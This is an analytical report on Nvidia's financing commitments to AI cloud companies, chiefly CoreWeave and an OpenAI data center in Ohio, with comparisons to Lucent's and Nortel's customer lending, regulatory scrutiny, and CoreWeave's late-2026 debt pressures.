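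Delivering chips does not always complete a sale. If Nvidia had secretly agreed to take back and refund any GPUs that CoreWeave couldn't rent out, the sale would not have been complete, even with the chips running in CoreWeave's data center. Under the publicly disclosed backstop, CoreWeave keeps the GPUs and the debt, and Nvidia buys only time on the machines.

If the backstop had committed Nvidia to rent the same chips for most of their useful life, at a price that repaid their full cost, auditors would have to ask whether Nvidia had really sold them. The relevant terms are secret, but in November 2025 CoreWeave expected to resell most of the capacity to others, which makes the arrangement look much less like a disguised refund.

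### Nvidia's memo on Enron

Enron, an American energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. The newsletter writer who prompted Nvidia's November 2025 memo to analysts had argued that slow-paying customers and growing inventories were signs of a similar fraud at Nvidia.

Nvidia replied in a memo that its business was sound and its reporting complete. It said it did not use special purpose entities, which are separate companies set up for a narrow purpose, to hide debt or inflate revenue. It also said that customers took 53 days to pay on average and that it had only one guarantee, with a disclosed maximum of $860 million.

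The comparison with Enron was weak, because the critic had not shown that Nvidia was hiding debt or inventing sales. But two of the figures in Nvidia's defense soon looked less reassuring. By January 25, 2026, two months after the memo, its lease guarantees for AI cloud companies had reached $3.5 billion. Customers also seem to have been paying more slowly by July 2026, when they owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales. The increase of about a week is not evidence of fraud, because Nvidia may have shipped more chips late in the quarter or given large customers longer to pay.

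Michael Burry, whose criticisms the memo also addressed, replied that he was comparing Nvidia with Cisco, not Enron. Cisco sold real network equipment, but its sales fell sharply when the dot-com boom ended. Jim Chanos told Yahoo Finance that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips. Both criticisms could be right even if Nvidia's accounts are correct.

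### What regulators have found

No regulator is known to have found misconduct in Nvidia's arrangements with CoreWeave as of early December 2026. However, the SEC is investigating Nvidia, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* on November 17. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive six days earlier. (Nvidia has since reinstated him, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).)

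Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported on November 20 that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting (Slashdot, *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC*, 2026). It was unclear which accounting issues interested the SEC (Tangermann, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, 2026), so the investigation may not concern CoreWeave.

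The SEC was already looking at AI companies more broadly. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that his main concern was whether investors were getting accurate information about important matters (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

A company can break disclosure rules even when its sales are real. In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining had contributed to growth in its gaming chip sales. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Investors are still suing over similar allegations, and in March 2026 a federal court allowed them to proceed as a class. A similar disclosure question could arise over CoreWeave if Nvidia's support were driving a large share of its growth and investors didn't know.

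### The AUDIT AI Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AUDIT AI Act on November 19, 2026, with Democrat Angela Alsobrooks and Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds. Faisal reported that Warner called Nvidia's backing of its chip buyers a systemic risk.

The bill would require public companies outside the financial sector to identify the entities and financing arrangements behind their AI infrastructure. These would include joint ventures, special purpose entities and major debt arrangements, as well as some leases, guarantees and servicing commitments. Companies would disclose them in annual and quarterly reports and when offering securities. The SEC would have 180 days to write the rules, according to Faisal. It could ask for details such as ownership stakes, debt levels, major counterparties and contractual commitments, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater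 disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026).

Companies would also have to disclose whether they have an AI policy and a board committee for AI. Those with significant exposure to AI would add a standard section on AI risks to their annual reports. The SEC would study whether current accounting properly reflects AI spending, including how long companies assume their equipment will last. A shorter assumed life would increase CoreWeave's reported losses.

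The bill had not become law by early December, and the draft its sponsors released had no bill number. Warner wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation first and hoped to advance the disclosure bill soon afterward. If the disclosure bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AUDIT AI Act would help investors see more of the relationship between Nvidia and CoreWeave, though much would depend on the SEC's rules.

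| What investors can't see now | Whether the bill would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Which cloud companies' leases Nvidia guarantees | Probably, if the SEC requires the names of major counterparties |
| Whether Nvidia counts the CoreWeave order among its AI cloud agreements | Possibly, if the SEC treats a capacity commitment as a financing arrangement |
| How much credit Nvidia and server makers give CoreWeave | Probably, if the amounts are large enough to count as major debt arrangements |
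| The price and number of GPUs in the backstop | Probably not, unless the SEC asks for detailed contract terms |
| How much Nvidia earns from customers it supports | Not under the listed disclosures |

Lenders would mostly fall outside these rules because the bill excludes financial companies. A separate June 2026 proposal, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), would have the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI.

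As described, neither bill would require disclosure of Nvidia's sales to companies whose shares it owns or whose capacity or leases it has promised to pay for. That figure would be the most useful one for judging the accusation of circular financing, though a complete count would have to include chips that reach those companies through server makers.

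## How much Nvidia has promised, and the comparison with telecom suppliers

The $6.3 billion CoreWeave order is a small part of what Nvidia has promised to AI companies. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the most Nvidia could owe under guarantees for other companies rose from less than $1 billion to about $118 billion, mostly for a single OpenAI data center project. Critics compare this support with the loans that the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel gave their customers before the telecom crash of 2001.

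### How the promises grew

| Nvidia's position | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services for its own use | $26 billion, covering all cloud agreements | $29 billion | Part of $102 billion in cloud and lease commitments |
| AI cloud agreements | Not listed separately | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| Maximum exposure under guarantees | $0.86 billion | $108.5 billion | About $118 billion |
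| Supply and capacity | $50.3 billion | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| Bills customers had not yet paid | $33.4 billion | $63.1 billion | $81.0 billion |

Nvidia changed its categories between these dates. In October 2025 it gave one figure for all its cloud agreements and said these agreements supported its research and DGX Cloud, a service for AI developers. By July 2026 it listed cloud services for its own research separately from AI cloud agreements, under which it pays for capacity that other customers don't take. If the old $26 billion included both kinds, the comparable figure for July is $65 billion, not $36 billion.

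The old figure probably included both. Nvidia reported that its cloud commitments rose from $12.6 billion to $26 billion in the quarter when it signed the CoreWeave order, which would account for almost half of the increase.

The AI cloud agreements then fell by $4 billion between July and October 2026. Strong demand could explain the drop, because Nvidia's commitment shrinks when other customers rent the capacity. But *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (박지은, 2026) reports that Nvidia also warned that some commitments may be reduced or canceled, so the drop could also mean that some cloud companies had failed to build.

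The July guarantee figure includes the $105 billion Ohio deal, which Nvidia signed in August, before it published the quarter's results. Without that deal, its guarantees on July 26 were $3.5 billion. The total including Ohio had risen by $9.5 billion by October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio still accounted for $105 billion of that total, so Nvidia's other guarantees had nearly quadrupled in three months, to about $13 billion.

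Some reports say that Nvidia guarantees leases for the neocloud Lambda. Nvidia's July filing doesn't confirm this, because it refers only to "select AI cloud partners." If Lambda was one of them, Nvidia's guarantee for it was at most $3.5 billion at the time, and less if other companies shared that total.

### The Ohio guarantee

The developer SB Energy is building a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI will rent. Nvidia has guaranteed defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment there, up to a total of $105 billion. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, as Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

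The campus has nine phases, and Nvidia's guarantee generally takes effect for each one when OpenAI's lease on it begins. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which is roughly calendar 2028. Its exposure on each phase should then decline over the 20-year lease. Colette Kress said in November 2026 that the support also depends on financing, land, power and the purchase of computers being under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

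Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways. It had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia may never be liable for the full $105 billion at once. If the nine phases are equal, Nvidia's exposure on each would start at about $11.7 billion. If one phase opens every six months and the exposure on each falls evenly to zero over 20 years, the exposure on the first eight would have fallen by a total of $10.5 billion by the time the last one opened. The guarantees would then peak at about $94.5 billion.

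Nvidia's actual cost would depend on how quickly the landlord found another tenant. In this example, the guaranteed payments on all nine phases come to $5.25 billion a year. If OpenAI defaulted and Nvidia had to pay until a new tenant moved in, two empty years would cost $10.5 billion and five would cost about $26 billion. With a 25 percent chance of default and a five-year search, the expected loss would be:

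**$26.25 billion × 25 percent = about $6.6 billion**

That is 6 percent of the cap. But OpenAI is the tenant in all nine phases, so in this example Nvidia would lose either nothing or about $26 billion. OpenAI would also be most likely to default in a slump, when a new tenant would be hardest to find.

Nvidia's potential sales explain why it took the risk. Kress said each generation of chips installed at the campus could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. At a 75% gross margin, one generation would earn Nvidia at least $112 billion in gross profit, more than the cap on the guarantee. The guarantee could therefore pay off even if OpenAI failed after one round of purchases, as long as OpenAI could pay for the chips and would not have bought them for another site anyway.

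Reports that Nvidia scaled back the deal are only partly right. In July, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, along with $350 billion of chip financing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, describes the smaller August commitment as a reduction. Per gigawatt, though, the guarantee hardly changed:

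**$250 billion ÷ 10 gigawatts = $25 billion**

**$105 billion ÷ 4.25 gigawatts = $24.7 billion**

Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. At the same rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

CoreWeave has no announced part in the Ohio project, but OpenAI is probably CoreWeave's largest customer. If OpenAI stopped paying its bills, Nvidia could owe rent in Ohio and lose money on its shares in OpenAI and CoreWeave. It could also have to pay for CoreWeave capacity that OpenAI no longer used, if the backstop covered it.

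### Longer payment terms

Nvidia also gives customers credit by waiting longer to be paid. Customers owed it $33.4 billion in October 2025, $63.1 billion in July 2026 and $81.0 billion in October 2026. Some of the increase reflects higher sales, but Lee (2026), in *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나*, calculates that unpaid bills rose from about 53 days of sales to 64 over the year. At 53 days, customers would have owed about $67 billion in October 2026, so slower payment accounts for roughly $14 billion of the increase.

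After the July results, when the figure stood at 60 days, the investor Tunguz suggested that the increase might have been a one-time change if the figure then stayed there or fell. If it kept climbing, Nvidia was probably extending more credit to buyers who couldn't fund their own growth. It did climb. But Nvidia's Kress attributed the July increase to longer terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers, who can usually borrow easily. Lee reports that in October the company also cited the timing of shipments of Rubin, its newest generation of chips.

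CoreWeave's credit rating is too low for the longer payment terms, which run up to a year. It could still benefit indirectly if a server maker with a better rating bought the chips on those terms and gave CoreWeave some of the extra time to pay.

Five direct customers accounted for 70 percent of what customers owed Nvidia in July 2026. The three largest accounted for 49 percent, down from 56 percent in January. Nvidia doesn't name these customers, and some may be server makers that sell to many cloud companies.

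### What the $530 billion total contains

*Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, published by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, uses a widely quoted total that comes from Nvidia's July figures. Only about a fifth of that $530 billion is guarantees.

| Part of the total | Amount | Does it support customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | No, Nvidia is buying parts |
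| Cloud services for Nvidia's research | $29 billion | Partly, because some of the sellers buy Nvidia's chips |
| Data center leases for Nvidia's own use | $25 billion | No |
| Planned share purchases | $25 billion | Mostly |
| Equipment and buildings | $8 billion | No |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | Yes |
| Leases Nvidia expects to hand to other companies | $20 billion | Yes |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | Yes |
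| **Total** | **$530.5 billion** | |

The first five rows make up Nvidia's $366 billion of ordinary commitments, and the next two add $56 billion. If all the planned share purchases count as support, about $190 billion of the total, or 36 percent, helps customers. Including the cloud services that Nvidia buys for its own research would raise that to 41 percent. The Ohio guarantee accounts for more than half of the $190 billion, and the CoreWeave order, at its full initial value, for about 3 percent.

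The $20 billion of leases is riskier for Nvidia than guarantees of the same size. Nvidia has signed these leases itself, for about 15 years each, and plans to reassign them to other companies. If it can't find anyone to take them, it must pay the rent even if no customer defaults.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a later total of $540 billion. It seems to include only these three items: $390 billion for supply, $32 billion of AI cloud agreements and $118 billion of guarantees. The same items came to $423.5 billion in July, so they grew by $116.5 billion in the following quarter. Supply accounted for $111 billion of that growth, and the two kinds of customer support for only $5.5 billion. The $540 billion is only $10 billion more than the previous quarter's total, apparently because that total included other promises as well.

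Nvidia has already lost money on supply commitments. After the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted inventory and purchase obligations, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a set of notes on that filing. Some supply agreements allow Nvidia to cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, so it may not owe the full $390 billion.

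The supply commitments also matter to the circular-financing debate because Nvidia, having agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of parts, has a strong incentive to keep its customers buying. If demand weakened in 2027, Nvidia might rather guarantee another neocloud's rent than pay for memory chips it couldn't use.

### Lucent, Nortel and Winstar

The United States opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, and dozens of new companies borrowed money to build networks. Equipment makers competed to supply them, partly by offering credit. By September 2000, Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, had committed to about $6.7 billion of customer loans and $1.4 billion of guarantees, together equal to about 24 percent of its yearly revenue. Customers had drawn less than half of the money. Estimates for Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, vary, but a commonly quoted figure of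 $3.1 billion was about 10 percent of its revenue.

Winstar, which provided internet and telephone service to businesses by radio, became the best-known failure. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion to build its network. In spring 2001, Lucent refused to advance roughly $90 million more. Winstar missed an interest payment and filed for bankruptcy in April. It had listed nearly $5 billion in assets, but its main business sold for about $42.5 million.

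Lucent lost roughly $700 million on Winstar. A bankruptcy judge later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its sales targets, and ordered Lucent to give up about $188 million that Winstar had repaid before the bankruptcy. No similar evidence about Nvidia and CoreWeave has emerged. CoreWeave did take some equipment early in 2026, but for its own reasons.

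When Lucent stopped supporting Winstar, Winstar failed within weeks and left Lucent with the bad loans. That outcome is also relevant to the argument by HSBC's Max Kettner that Nvidia could simply stop supporting its customers if spending went too far.

Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001 and 2002. That was about 43 percent of its earlier loan and guarantee commitments, although it also covered ordinary unpaid bills. Lucent's net losses over the same two years were about $28 billion, mostly from falling sales, restructuring and writedowns rather than from the loans. Nortel lost $27 billion in 2001, largely because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought during the boom.

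### The same ratio for Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October 2026 was $361.7 billion. This is the sum of the $68.1 billion Nvidia reported for the January quarter, the $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion Nvidia (2026) reported for the next two quarters, and $115.8 billion for the October quarter.

| Company and support counted | Support | Yearly revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
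| Lucent, loans and guarantees, 2000 | $8.1 billion | $33.8 billion | 24 percent |
| Nortel, customer financing, 2000 | About $3.1 billion | $30.3 billion | 10 percent |
| Nvidia, guarantees only | $118 billion | $361.7 billion | 33 percent |
| Nvidia, guarantees and AI cloud agreements | $150 billion | $361.7 billion | 41 percent |
| Nvidia, the same without Ohio | $45 billion | $361.7 billion | 12 percent |

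Whether Nvidia looks worse than Lucent or about the same as Nortel depends on how we count its Ohio guarantee. Lucent's customers could draw most of their loans within a few years, whereas the Ohio guarantee doesn't begin until about 2028 and then runs for decades. Dividing the guarantee by a single year's revenue therefore overstates the burden, but leaving it out ignores Nvidia's largest promise.

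The table also omits the $42.4 billion Nvidia spent on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, equal to 24 percent of its revenue in that period. Some of those companies are not customers, so we can't add the whole amount to the ratio. But Nvidia has already paid this money, and shareholders usually recover less than lenders when a company fails.

### How far the comparison holds

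Jim Chanos, the short seller, has compared AI spending with the telecom boom. Peddie, who runs a market research firm, thinks Nvidia is "shifting from a tech company to a finance company" and that its deals raise real concerns about circular financing. Nvidia rejects the comparison, and Kress said in August 2026 that it was not making loans and that its "risk is limited," according to Fortune (2026).

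She is right that most of Nvidia's support isn't loans, but Lucent's commitments included guarantees too, and a supplier that guarantees a customer's debt can lose as much as one that lends the money.

Nvidia's cash flow is a better defense. In fiscal 1999, near the height of the boom, Lucent reported a profit of $4.8 billion, but its operations used slightly more cash than they brought in. Nvidia's operations generated $48.3 billion in cash in the October 2026 quarter alone, equal to 74 percent of its net income, according to Lee. In the July quarter, the figure was only 40 percent. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, and it could cut such payouts if it needed the cash to cover its guarantees.

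If Nvidia lost 43 percent of its guarantees and AI cloud agreements, the same share that Lucent set aside, the loss would be about $65 billion, close to its net income for that quarter. Nvidia could survive that, but its profits would probably be falling at the same time, as Lucent's revenue fell by more than half in the two years after the boom.

The financial strength of Nvidia's customers is harder to judge. Its data center sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were $60.1 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion went to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to these customers had nearly tripled in a year, raising their share of data center revenue from about 31 to 44 percent. Tunguz notes that customers outside the hyperscalers generally have weaker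 finances and expects Nvidia to finance more of their purchases. Lucent also had many strong customers, including the big regional telephone companies, but its losses came mainly from its startup customers.

CoreWeave falls between a startup like Winstar and an established company. Like Winstar, it relies on outside money to keep building. But Winstar sold mostly to small and medium-sized businesses, while CoreWeave has take-or-pay contracts with Microsoft and Meta, both of which can pay even if their AI projects fail.

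Nvidia's chips lose value faster than much of what the telecom companies built. A fiber-optic cable can last for decades, and later owners made good use of cables they bought cheaply after the crash. CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years. A surplus of GPUs should therefore disappear sooner as old chips wear out or become too expensive to run, but lenders who seize them have less time to recover their money.

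The Ohio guarantee covers assets that last longer. A building with a large power supply would still be useful after its first chips were obsolete, and power was scarce in 2026. Kress argued in August that Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable," so other customers could use it if one partner changed its plans. Her argument is good if only OpenAI fails but poor if demand falls everywhere, because Nvidia would then be looking for new tenants for Ohio and new customers for its neoclouds at the same time.

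Unused capacity is the clearest difference so far. After the telecom crash, most of the fiber that companies had laid across the United States was dark, meaning it carried no traffic. Companies had deliberately laid some of it as spare, since extra fiber costs little once a trench is open. But bandwidth prices were already falling quickly before the crash, whereas GPU rents rose in 2026.

Telecom executives had also believed that demand was almost unlimited. In the late 1990s, many of them repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Even that very fast growth was not enough to fill the networks they had borrowed to build.

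## What happened when CoreWeave's funding tightened in late 2026

On November 10, 2026, CoreWeave reported record quarterly revenue. The same day, it ruled out selling more unsecured debt at the yields investors wanted, although such debt had paid for much of its growth that year. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the next day, and within a week his interim successor had promised to be more careful about which customers Nvidia helped.

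### The third-quarter results

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion, up 168 percent in a year |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Adjusted operating income | $379 million |
| Net interest expense | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Cash from operations | $1.98 billion |
| Cash spent on equipment | $9.44 billion |
| Debt at the end of September | $46.9 billion |
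| Debt and leases together | $66.2 billion |

Most of these figures appear in Global Data Center Hub's account of the results. The net loss comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), and the total including leases comes from Faisal. Adjusted operating income leaves out share-based pay and some other costs.

Analysts' average revenue forecast had been $3.55 billion. CoreWeave raised its own revenue forecast for the year from between $12.4 billion and $13.2 billion to between $13.0 billion and $13.3 billion, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). It also made an operating profit after three quarterly losses in a row.

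Interest was still more than twice adjusted operating income in the third quarter, down from five times in the second, when interest was $640 million and adjusted operating income was $128 million, by Fortune's figures. CoreWeave's forecasts for the fourth quarter imply a ratio of about 1.4. Interest also fell from 25 to 23 percent of revenue between the second and third quarters. If these trends continued, CoreWeave could cover its interest from operating income sometime in 2027, but it would still have to repay the loans.

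### Why money became harder to raise

CoreWeave has to pay for machines before they earn most of their revenue, so the faster it grows, the more money it has to raise. Its spending on equipment exceeded its cash from operations by $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $5.7 billion in the second and $7.5 billion in the third.

Investors willing to cover a gap of $5 billion a quarter might hesitate at $7.5 billion, even if every data center was full. They already held a lot of CoreWeave's debt, which rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Of that, $14.5 billion came from the parent company's senior and convertible notes.

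CoreWeave's existing bonds yielded about 16 percent in late November, Faisal reported. A bond's yield is the return a buyer would earn at its current price. CoreWeave had agreed to pay a fixed 9.625 percent on the notes it sold in June, so a similar bond with five years left would have to sell for about $79 per $100 of debt to yield 16 percent.

The higher yield does not raise CoreWeave's interest payments on existing debt, but buyers of new debt would expect a similar return. At 16 percent, another $5 billion of notes would cost $800 million a year in interest, compared with about $480 million at the June rate. Chief executive Michael Intrator said CoreWeave would not use the unsecured market at such yields, adding, "Nor do we need to." Finance chief Nitin Agrawal said this would apply through 2027.

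Selling shares had also become less attractive. CoreWeave's stock lost more than 40 percent in October as investors worried about an AI bubble, according to trend.at. The stock rose after the results but fell 12 percent on November 20, closing at $39.51. An analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even after the strong quarter.

CoreWeave had set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them would raise $1.7 billion at the early December price of about $48, compared with $3.8 billion at the $109 that Jane Street paid in April.

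### Almost $11 billion due in 2027

At the end of September, CoreWeave had $10.97 billion of principal to repay in 2027, up from $6.18 billion three months earlier. The 2027 repayments made up nearly a quarter of the $47.5 billion it was scheduled to repay in total. These figures exclude interest and data center rent.

Part of the increase probably comes from the newer chip-backed loans. CoreWeave drew a net $5.1 billion on them during the third quarter, and repayments on several start between November 2026 and mid-2027. Lenders have first claim on the customer rent that backs each loan, so CoreWeave should be able to make many of these payments without raising new money.

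Cape Fear Advisors estimates that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62 percent of the principal due in 2027, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, lies outside the chip-backed loans. The parent company has to find the money for that portion.

Some of this debt is credit from suppliers. CoreWeave owed $6.9 billion under vendor financing that the parent company must repay, up from $4.2 billion in June. Server makers may have provided much or all of it. If it came from Nvidia, it would be more than three times the size of Nvidia's January share purchase.

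CoreWeave said it could fund most of its needs through 2027 with customer prepayments, loans against contracts, vendor financing and its own cash flow. The $9 billion of prepayments and deposits it expected by early February would help a great deal. But customers who pay in advance expect computing in return, so CoreWeave can't use all the money to repay old debt unless it finds another way to pay for the servers those customers will use.

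Loans against contracts can also leave the parent company to pay part of the related capital spending. CoreWeave said such loans could finance 70 to 100 percent of that spending, and the newest loan Cape Fear Advisors reviewed covered only 70 percent, so the parent would have to fund the other 30 percent.

### The loan backed by Meta

Investors were still eager to lend when Meta was expected to pay. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026) reported that CoreWeave arranged a six-year, $4.35 billion loan in early December, backed by chips it will use for a Meta contract, and that investors offered more than $10 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts the orders at more than $8 billion, still almost twice the size of the loan.

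The demand let CoreWeave cut the new loan's margin over the benchmark rate from 3.25 to 3 percentage points. The floating-rate part of its March loan, which was backed by Meta contracts, had a margin of 2.25 points, so even CoreWeave's safest kind of borrowing had become more expensive. CoreWeave sold the new loan at 98.75 cents on the dollar, so it will receive about $4.3 billion and repay $4.35 billion.

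*CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026) put the loan's expected yield at 7 to 7.5 percent and the yield on CoreWeave's own bonds at 18 percent. The money would go into escrow, and CoreWeave would draw on it as it bought Nvidia GPUs for a data center in Dalton, Georgia. The loan would therefore help CoreWeave order more chips but not repay its 2027 debt.

Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, suggests that CoreWeave's shareholders may be paid last. The loan's lenders have first claim on the Meta chips and the rent from them, and CoreWeave's bondholders and shareholders depend on whatever is left. Each such loan can make CoreWeave's bonds riskier, even when the loan itself is very safe.

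Meta's credit rating also doesn't protect lenders if a data center is finished late. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave* that, under CoreWeave's published contracts, a customer's duty to pay depends on the company delivering the service. Meta could therefore owe nothing for servers that weren't running, even if it were able to pay.

### Nvidia's change of chief executive

Huang resigned on November 11, and the news came out the next day. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors Huang left after the "disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct." The stated reason did not involve CoreWeave or Nvidia's support for its customers. *Jensen Huang Resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (Vincent, 2026) discusses the resignation in the context of a wider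 corporate and national security controversy.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's longtime finance chief, became interim chief executive. On the November 17 earnings call, she said Nvidia would take "a very strong look" at which companies it helped finance, Faisal reported. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* (2026) described her message as "cautious backstopping." She did not say Nvidia would stop supporting neoclouds or withdraw from deals it had already signed.

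*'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the retreat was broader and that Huang himself had started to pull back. According to the Journal, he and Kress began questioning the returns on some deals about a month after Nvidia announced a financing program in July, and by the end of August Nvidia had paused some deals in progress. In October, Huang reportedly told neocloud executives in Berlin to get their customers to pay upfront. He added that he could give all their capacity to Elon Musk, who wanted it.

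Nvidia's published commitments don't show much of a retreat. Its AI cloud agreements shrank between July and October, but its guarantees grew by more. The October figures predate Kress's promotion, so they can't show how she would apply her policy.

According to the Journal, Huang told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. If so, some of the chips Nvidia helped CoreWeave buy might not have found another buyer, which would strengthen the critics' case. But Nvidia also raised GPU prices in August, and Huang's remark about Musk suggests that he saw plenty of demand.

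Jones said on November 17 that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but CBS News later reported that Nvidia had reinstated him. If he is back, Kress's promise may not remain Nvidia's policy. Even so, CoreWeave could not rely on getting easier funding, because the pullback reportedly began while Huang was in charge.

### What changed for CoreWeave

By December 6, neither company had announced any change to Nvidia's existing commitments to CoreWeave. The backstop still ran to April 2032, and CoreWeave had already received the $2 billion for its shares. Some of the $4 billion fall in Nvidia's AI cloud agreements could relate to CoreWeave, but Nvidia doesn't break the total down by company.

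A stricter policy would affect help that Nvidia had not yet promised, such as the support with land, power and buildings that the companies left undefined in January. If Nvidia refused to guarantee leases or allow more time to pay for chips, CoreWeave would need more money from customers and lenders just as its old debts came due.

### How a shortfall would spread

Suppose CoreWeave buys $1 billion of servers with an $800 million loan at 9 percent interest, which it repays evenly over 53 months. It rents the servers to one customer and earns $400 million a year after running costs, but the customer goes bankrupt at the end of the first year. CoreWeave finds new customers for half the servers at the old price.

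| Stage | In the example | Who loses money |
|---|---|---|
| The customer defaults | Rent of $400 million a year stops | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave takes back the capacity | New customers pay $200 million a year | CoreWeave, on the empty half |
| The backstop may apply | Nvidia pays up to $200 million a year if it covers these servers, and nothing if it doesn't | Nvidia |
| Lenders apply the loan's tests | CoreWeave owes $229 million in the second year, or $321 million with a 1.4 times safety margin | The parent company, which must add money |
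| The parent runs short | It sells shares cheaply or stops paying some debts | Shareholders, then unsecured creditors |
| Lenders take the servers | They are owed $619 million at the start of the second year | Lenders, if the servers are worth less |

If the backstop covers the empty servers, CoreWeave's income returns to $400 million and it can pay the lenders comfortably. Without the backstop, the parent has to add $29 million to make the year's payments. The parent would need $121 million to pass the 1.4 test, if the lenders let it use its own money for that.

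While computing was scarce, CoreWeave could probably avoid all this by renting every server to new customers. A delayed data center would be worse in one respect, because CoreWeave would have no working servers to rent to anyone else and would receive no backstop payment.

CoreWeave's loan agreements can require it to repay debt early when a customer contract loses value. Under two of its older loans, CoreWeave must pay down enough debt to keep expected contract cash at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments. Suppose a customer owes $1.4 billion over the rest of its contract and the remaining loan payments total $1 billion. If CoreWeave cuts the customer's bill to $1.12 billion, the contract supports only $800 million of loan payments, and CoreWeave may have to repay about $200 million early.

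One of the two loan agreements, which CoreWeave amended in September 2025, also protects the lenders if CoreWeave reduces or shortens certain customer contracts. The scheduled repayments cannot fall below their previous level unless the lenders agree. If CoreWeave cut a struggling customer's rent, it could therefore still owe the lenders the original amounts.

The parent company guarantees most of the chip-backed loans. According to Global Data Center Hub, lenders can pursue it for $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion total debt. A problem with one customer can therefore become a problem for the whole company. The share price would probably fall at the first sign of trouble, long before lenders seized any servers.

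The outcome would then depend on the market for used chips. If the servers had lost 45 percent of their value in the first year, for example, the lenders would have to claim about $69 million from the parent.

### What the backstop could contribute in 2027

If no other customer wanted the covered capacity in 2027, Nvidia would owe CoreWeave about $956 million for the year, assuming the order is spread evenly over its term. Compared with the principal due, that is:

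**$0.956 billion ÷ $10.97 billion = 8.7 percent**

Nvidia's payment would cover about one month of the principal due that year. Interest at the rate CoreWeave forecast for the fourth quarter would add roughly $4.4 billion, bringing the year's total to more than $15 billion. The payment would cover about 6 percent of that total.

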